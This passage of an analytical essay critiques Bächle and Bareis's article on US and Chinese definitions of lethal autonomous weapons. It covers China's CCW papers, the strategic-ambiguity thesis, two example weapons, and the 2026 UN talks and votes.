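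Bächle and Bareis also missed a later paper, the *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Regulating Military Applications* (2021), although they meant to include every relevant CCW paper. The Chinese foreign ministry published it that December, and the United Nations disarmament office, UNODA, lists it among the working papers of the Sixth Review Conference.

In that paper, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs wrote that weapon systems using AI "must be under human control" and that people should be able to suspend them at any time. The ministry did not define LAWS and expected countries to go on developing advanced weapons, but it asked them to show restraint in AI research and not to seek "absolute military advantage". The paper makes the impossibility of termination look less bizarre as a criterion. If a responsible weapon is one that people can always stop, it makes some sense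 to describe the forbidden weapon as one that they can't, though this definition is still very convenient for a country that wants to build weapons that people can stop.

### Whether the narrowness is deliberate

Kania, an American specialist on the Chinese military, argued in April 2018 that China was practising "strategic ambiguity". The Chinese air force had released details of a contest for fully autonomous drone swarms on the same day that Chinese diplomats called for a ban. She suggested that a ban on weapons with the five characteristics could be symbolic and implicitly legitimise all the others. She also compared the definition with one in a 2011 PLA dictionary, which describes an "artificial intelligence weapon" as one that uses AI to pursue, distinguish and destroy enemy targets automatically. The dictionary defines a different term, so the comparison isn't exact, but it shows that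 Chinese officers could describe such weapons without mentioning evolution or unstoppable machines.

Kania connected this with legal warfare, and thought that China might also want to put pressure on democracies, whose voters care more about the issue. Bächle and Bareis follow her closely in describing a symbolic ban that legitimises other weapons and explaining it by legal warfare, but they cite her essay only for China's general attitude to international cooperation. They are also less cautious. She wrote that China "might be strategically ambiguous" to keep its flexibility, while they write that its vague criteria have the "intended effect" of preserving it.

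Kania also gave a reason to doubt that the PLA wants uncontrollable weapons. Its commanders prize central control and hesitate to give even human subordinates much freedom. If that is right, China could sincerely support a ban on such weapons because it would not be giving up anything it wants.

Chinese delegates to the Group of Governmental Experts denied that the definition is narrow when Qiao-Franco and Bode interviewed them for *Weaponised Artificial Intelligence and Chinese Practices of Human–Machine Interaction* (2023). The delegates thought that rapid progress could soon produce weapons without any human oversight, especially in advanced countries such as the United States. They may have held this view for some time. In November 2017, months before the definition appeared, Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that reports on the talks, wrote that China had described a "dystopian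 view of the future" to the meeting. If the fear is genuine, the five characteristics describe an enemy's weapon that Chinese officials fear. This would fit the concept of a sociotechnical imaginary, which includes shared fears, better than the idea of a strategic signifier.

The delegates' answer deserves more weight than Bächle and Bareis, who interviewed nobody, could give it, but diplomats can be expected to defend their government's wording. A fear of weapons without human oversight explains why autonomy is on the list, but not why a ban should cover only autonomous weapons that also kill indiscriminately, learn by themselves and cannot be stopped. Frightened delegates would presumably have pressed for a treaty, too. TIME reported from the August 2019 session that the Chinese contributed "just the minimum" while Russia quibbled over the text. One campaigner who watched had the impression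 that the Chinese delegates were "happy to hang back".

Qiao-Franco and Bode also consider the definition narrow. They attribute China's ambivalence to competing practices in its economy, science, defence and diplomacy. The ambivalence could therefore have arisen without anyone planning it. Diplomats may want to support a ban while technology officials want to protect AI from regulation, and a very narrow definition would satisfy both. The sentence in the 2018 paper about not impeding AI fits this explanation at least as well as it fits lawfare.

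### The Chinese position since 2022

China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022), which the United Nations issued in August after that year's expert sessions, separates the definition of the weapon from the proposed ban. China now proposed to focus on "autonomous weapons platforms with a lethal mission payload", a fairly broad category. It repeated the five characteristics almost word for word, but used them to describe "unacceptable" autonomous weapons. States could prohibit these through a legal instrument, again following the example of blinding lasers. "Acceptable" weapons may be highly autonomous as long as they stay under human control, comply with the law of war and can be suspended by people at any time. Each country would choose how to regulate them.

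The proposal addresses part of the article's criticism, because China no longer defines autonomous weapons so narrowly that almost none would qualify. It confirms another part, because China has now written that the prohibition would apply to weapons with "all of the five characteristics", whereas the 2018 wording had left a little doubt about whether a weapon needed every one. The two categories also leave a large gap between them. For example, the proposal has no rule for a missile that nobody can recall after launch but that reliably distinguishes warships from ferries. The missile wouldn't count as unacceptable, because it doesn't kill indiscriminately, or as acceptable, because nobody can suspend it. China did concede that autonomy and evolution need more specific criteria.

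China's position has changed little since. Gerald Mako, a researcher at Cambridge, found in the Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (2026) that Chinese contributions through the 2025 sessions used the same threshold of five characteristics. In October 2025 China told the United Nations General Assembly's disarmament committee that it supported negotiating a binding instrument "when the conditions are mature", meaning after states had agreed on what the instrument should cover. Because the CCW works by consensus, China can itself block that agreement. In November it abstained on a resolution urging progress towards an instrument, which 156 states voted for and the United States and Russia voted against.

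China's *Working paper* (2025), dated 27 November, contains no definition and no request for a protocol. China called the CCW "the most appropriate forum" and asked for a balance between military needs and humanitarian concerns, but it wrote more about clearing landmines. It named the 2021 position paper, which is missing from the article's list, among its contributions to the debate. Mako saw no new Chinese working papers and no shift in rhetoric by early 2026.

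Given these later papers, "strategic ambiguity" describes China's conduct better than its definition of autonomous weapons. It has been fairly clear since 2022 which weapons China would ban, but it is much less clear whether China wants a treaty soon, or at all.

### Chinese sources

Bächle and Xiran Liu read state media articles in Chinese for their 2025 chapter, but these fill only part of the gap that the reliance on translations had left. State media mainly show what the authorities want people to believe. They don't show whether readers believe it or what the delegates in Geneva meant by "evolution", and they can't replace the PLA's own writing on the Three Warfares.

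Carrozza and Sverdrup-Thygeson (2026), in *China and the Ethics of Military AI*, offer evidence better suited to the article's argument, since they map the debate inside China using official, military and academic sources. They find that China uses ambiguity strategically to balance international cooperation against national security, which supports the article's main claim with a wider range of evidence. They also find that Chinese sources strongly insist on human control under the Party's leadership, much as Kania had expected. They describe an active ethical debate among Chinese writers, which Bächle and Bareis could hardly have detected in thirteen official documents.

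## Whether loose definitions block a treaty, and how the article has been received

Bächle and Bareis never set out their argument about regulation step by step, but it amounts to this:

1. States can restrict a weapon only if they agree on what it is.
2. The American definition is so broad that new weapons look like old ones that worried nobody.
3. The Chinese definition is so strict that hardly any real weapon meets it.
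4. Both governments intend this, because it leaves their own programmes free.
5. Attempts to regulate the weapons therefore fail.

In their conclusion, Bächle and Bareis call the result a "paradoxical double-bind" in which new weapons either look like familiar ones and so seem legitimate, or fall short of complete independence and so don't count as autonomous.

Bächle and Bareis assert the link between disputed definitions and failed regulation more than they argue for it. Early in the article they write that disagreement over the word "autonomy" led to the failure to regulate "as a direct consequence". They cite a 2018 policy brief by Lang, van Munster and Schott for the Danish Institute for International Studies, *Failure to define killer robots means failure to regulate them*. Elsewhere they claim only that differing definitions make consensus at the United Nations more difficult, which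 is much easier to defend.

### Two weapons under two definitions

The Harpy is an Israeli loitering munition, a drone that carries a warhead and circles an area until it finds a target. It homes in on enemy radar signals and dives into the source. Its operators choose the area and launch it, but they don't need to know which radar it will hit. Israel sold it to China in the 1990s, so it is a real case for both China and the United States.

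The other example is a hypothetical drone that learns from each flight which vehicles are military, then picks and attacks its targets by itself, while a supervisor can switch it off at any time.

| | Pentagon's definition | China's 2018 definition |
|---|---|---|
| Harpy | Included, because it finds and attacks a radar without further human input | Excluded, because it attacks only radars and doesn't learn |
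| Learning drone with an off switch | Included, because supervised weapons count and learning makes no difference | Excluded, because people can stop it and it distinguishes between targets |

The Harpy has three of the five characteristics in the Chinese definition: it is lethal, nobody takes part once it is in the air, and nobody can recall the original version. Under the American definition, an official might try to class it as semi-autonomous by arguing that the operator had selected a "specific target group", the radars in one area. This is the same loophole as with the LRASM missile.

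So both weapons meet the American definition and neither meets the Chinese one. As Bächle and Bareis say, delegations that started from these two texts would be talking about different things. A ban on all weapons that meet the Chinese definition would leave both legal, while a ban on all weapons that meet the American definition would outlaw both of them and the Phalanx.

That last consequence is probably the best argument for the article's claim about the United States. Under a broad definition, a ban would require navies to give up so much that none would accept it. But a broad definition is an obstacle only to a treaty that applies the same rule to every weapon it covers. A treaty can instead ban some of the weapons and restrict the others, and many governments now favour this two-tier approach.

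Bächle and Bareis also treat overly broad and overly narrow definitions as signs of the same evasion. This charge is hard to refute because they believe that no definition can settle what an autonomous weapon is, so any government's wording would leave some loophole, and they don't describe a definition that would count as evidence of good faith.

### Whether a treaty needs a definition first

States have made treaties without defining their central terms. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 doesn't define where outer space begins or what counts as the "weapons of mass destruction" it bans from orbit. States can also settle definitions during negotiations. Those that banned cluster munitions in 2008 negotiated outside the CCW and settled which weapons to ban and which to exempt in the final round of talks in Dublin. States need to agree on what a treaty covers by the end of negotiations, and even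 then the agreement can be rough.

Vague language can also help states agree. In a passage that Bächle and Bareis quote in a note, Merel Ekelhof observes that linguistic indeterminacy didn't stop states from claiming consensus that international law applies to autonomous weapons and that lawful use requires some form of human involvement. She thinks it "may even have facilitated" those claims, but that it also makes the consensus empty, or at least weaker. Bächle and Bareis don't discuss what this means for their own argument. If Ekelhof is right, loose wording makes agreement easier but less valuable, which is a serious problem but a different one from deadlock.

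The consensus rule raises a further difficulty for the claim that loose definitions block a treaty, because a government that doesn't want one can simply refuse, without confusing anyone. Arguing about definitions may look less obstructive than refusing, but then the government is using the argument to hide a decision it has already made. A better definition would expose the refusal, but the government could still refuse.

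### Whether the confusion is intended

Bächle and Bareis infer from the texts that the two states "deliberately" exploit ambiguity. But the texts may not show intent, since an official who is unsure what a term means could write the same sentence as one who wants to confuse other delegations.

In 2018 the German delegation required a weapon to have self-awareness to count as autonomous, which excludes even more than China's definition does. Bächle and Bareis remark in a note that Germany "went even further into the science fiction genre", but they don't ask how this affects their reading of China. If an unrealistic definition shows that a government is protecting its weapons programmes, Germany was protecting its own. If the Germans had merely misunderstood the technology, or borrowed a philosophical idea of autonomy that doesn't suit machines, the Chinese could have made a similar mistake.

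Bareis has since moved some way towards this second explanation. In his dissertation he attributes part of the confusion to decision makers' poor understanding of AI. The two explanations are compatible, since a diplomat may adopt a muddled definition innocently and keep it because it is useful. The argument about regulation doesn't depend on intent, because two incompatible definitions get in the way of an agreement whether or not anyone planned it. But without evidence of intent, Bächle and Bareis can't accuse either state of bad faith.

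Bächle and Bareis make a similar accusation against Germany and France over their 2017 proposal for a non-binding declaration. In their method section, they describe the two countries as "trying to mediate" between states that opposed a ban and states that wanted binding rules. In their conclusion, they write that the same proposal "just seems to be another manoeuvre to circumvent tight regulation" and call it part of a "fig leaf strategy". Their evidence is that neither country was on the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' list of supporters of a ban, and that the United States had used the initiative as a model for its own code of conduct. Neither fact shows why the two governments made the proposal, since a mediator would also have stayed off the list, and Germany and France couldn't control who borrowed from their proposal.

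France and Germany's later record is mixed. In July 2022 they and five other European states submitted a paper to the CCW that went beyond a declaration, proposing to outlaw weapons that operate completely outside human control and to regulate other autonomous weapons. A sceptic could reply that, again, almost no weapons fall into the first category. In November 2026, according to BriefTea's *Russia blocks UN treaty on autonomous weapons, defying 100+ nations*, a very short summary of a Guardian report, France and Germany resisted being bound, as did Britain and the United States. If that is accurate, it supports the suspicion of 2022, though the summary doesn't specify what the two governments objected to.

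### The talks up to November 2026

The CCW's Sixth Review Conference, in December 2021, didn't start treaty negotiations. In 2023 the members asked the Group of Governmental Experts to work out the elements of a possible "instrument" by 2026, without deciding whether it would be binding. The drafts of 2024 and 2025 defined LAWS by function, as weapons that can identify or select a target and engage it without human intervention in those tasks. This definition is close to the Pentagon's, which Bächle and Bareis consider too vague to regulate anything.

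The group finished on 5 September 2026, with nearly 130 countries agreeing on a text that defines lethal autonomous weapon systems, according to an AFP story published by Geo News, *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). By Bächle and Bareis's account, this should have removed a main obstacle to a treaty.

For Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, 谭 (2026), in *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款*, summarised a Washington Post investigation based on documents and three people with knowledge of the talks. It reported that American and Russian diplomats had several safeguards deleted from the same text on the last day. The deleted passages required that the weapons work predictably and reliably, that ethics be considered in their use, and that people review AI-identified targets before an attack. The changes were made in a closed meeting, with the UN's cameras off and civil society observers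 out of the room. Each of the two countries brought about ten lawyers, nearly twice as many people as other delegations had, and small delegations couldn't keep up with the changes.

Some of the passages that the United States deleted from the international text resembled requirements it already imposed on itself in the Pentagon's 2023 directive, so it is unlikely to have deleted them because it couldn't understand them. More likely, it didn't want other states to hold it to them, or wanted to remain free to drop them, since President Trump had ordered a revision of the directive in June.

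In October, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed 25 days of negotiations in 2027 to produce a draft protocol that year. Løvold (2026) reports in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* that the seven countries specified no prohibitions but wanted to build on the elements from September. Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the responsible committee, then proposed a slower timetable ending in 2028.

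The Seventh Review Conference opened on 16 November, and Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. By the middle of the week, 98 states supported a binding instrument, according to the Stop Killer Robots campaign's *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. The most detailed account of what followed is Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026), a Lex International newsletter article. The group advocates a treaty, so the article isn't neutral, but Løvold records the successive drafts closely.

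By Thursday evening, delegations had put every operative part of Schialer's proposal in square brackets, which mark disputed text. Some wanted to replace "negotiate" with "consider and formulate", and "protocol" with "instrument or instruments". They also disagreed over whether the result should create new law or clarify existing law. On Friday a "framework protocol" appeared in the text, though nobody seemed sure what that term meant. During the night it became a protocol, then an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements". At about two in the morning the draft still referred to negotiating an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and they had been removed by half past three.

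The conference ended on 21 November with a mandate to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" by 2028. *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, quotes Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, who called this a "significant achievement" but conceded that the glass might be half empty. Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted negotiations on an agreement to begin in 2026.

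### What divided the states

Løvold mentions no dispute over the definition of the weapon at this conference. Delegations argued about whether to negotiate, whether the outcome would bind them and whether it would prohibit anything. Russia, which Bächle and Bareis don't analyse, held out longest. Its delegation reportedly said it had no instructions from Moscow to agree to negotiations of any kind, so no definition would have changed its position.

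The votes in the UN General Assembly suggest the same about the United States. In December 2023 the Assembly adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons by 152 votes to 4, with the United States in favour and China abstaining. By November 2025 the United States was voting against, while China abstained again. On 29 October 2026 the Assembly's disarmament committee called on the CCW to "advance to negotiations", with 163 states in favour, five against and nine abstaining. The five were the United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*).

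The American vote changed while the Pentagon's definition stayed the same, so the definition can't explain the change. Better explanations are that the United States had a new president and that the resolutions had become more demanding. In 2023 the Assembly mainly asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views, whereas the later resolutions pressed for progress towards an instrument.

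By 2025 Washington was voting no in public, so it had little use for the cover that an unsettled definition provides. That cover may have been more useful to China, which has repeatedly avoided a clear yes or no. China's official view is also that negotiations should wait until states agree on what the instrument covers. Among the major powers, this is the closest match to the behaviour Bächle and Bareis describe.

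Their argument fits the earlier years of the talks better than the end. Delegations spent a long time debating what an autonomous weapon was while armed forces acquired more of them. That debate caused delay, even if the definition was never the final obstacle. Bächle and Bareis were also right that states use loose words to keep their options open, though by 2026 the words they used for this were "elaborate" and "instrument". Ekelhof's observation applies to both words, which 128 parties could accept because they settle so little.

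### Reception and the 2025 book

*Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by Stefka Schmid, Bao-Chau Pham and Anna-Katharina Ferl, cites the article and also compares official AI documents from the United States and China, adding the European Union. They focus more on reassurance than on deterrence, asking how governments use visions of AI to give people "ontological security", a stable sense of who they are and what to expect, as well as physical safety. They find that all three present AI as a useful capability with manageable risks, and they regard this shared view as possible common ground. Bächle and Bareis read similar documents less hopefully. They also found that the United States and China link technology to national order, but they concluded that it fuels rivalry.

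No published criticism seems to discuss the article at length, so its mistakes about the Congressional Research Service papers and the date of China's speech have probably gone unchallenged in print. Anyone who cites it as evidence that American policy hardened in 2022 should check the earlier papers first.

Bächle and Bareis have developed the idea mostly by themselves. Their 2022 article announced *The Realities of Autonomous Weapons*, a volume edited with Christoph Ernst, and cited it for the claim that popular culture, fiction and press images influence how people imagine these weapons. This claim was background to the article's analysis of two governments, but the mixture of existing and imagined weapons is the main subject of the published volume's introduction. The plural "realities" fits because a weapon that doesn't exist can still affect budgets, fears and diplomatic positions.

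This broader approach is more charitable to the officials. If films, news reports and forecasts shape what they take an autonomous weapon to be, a delegation could, without any strategic motive, propose defining it as a machine that evolves or becomes self-aware. In the 2022 article, Bächle and Bareis also remark that fact and fiction are mixed throughout the debate, but they treat the mixture as something the two states deliberately exploit.
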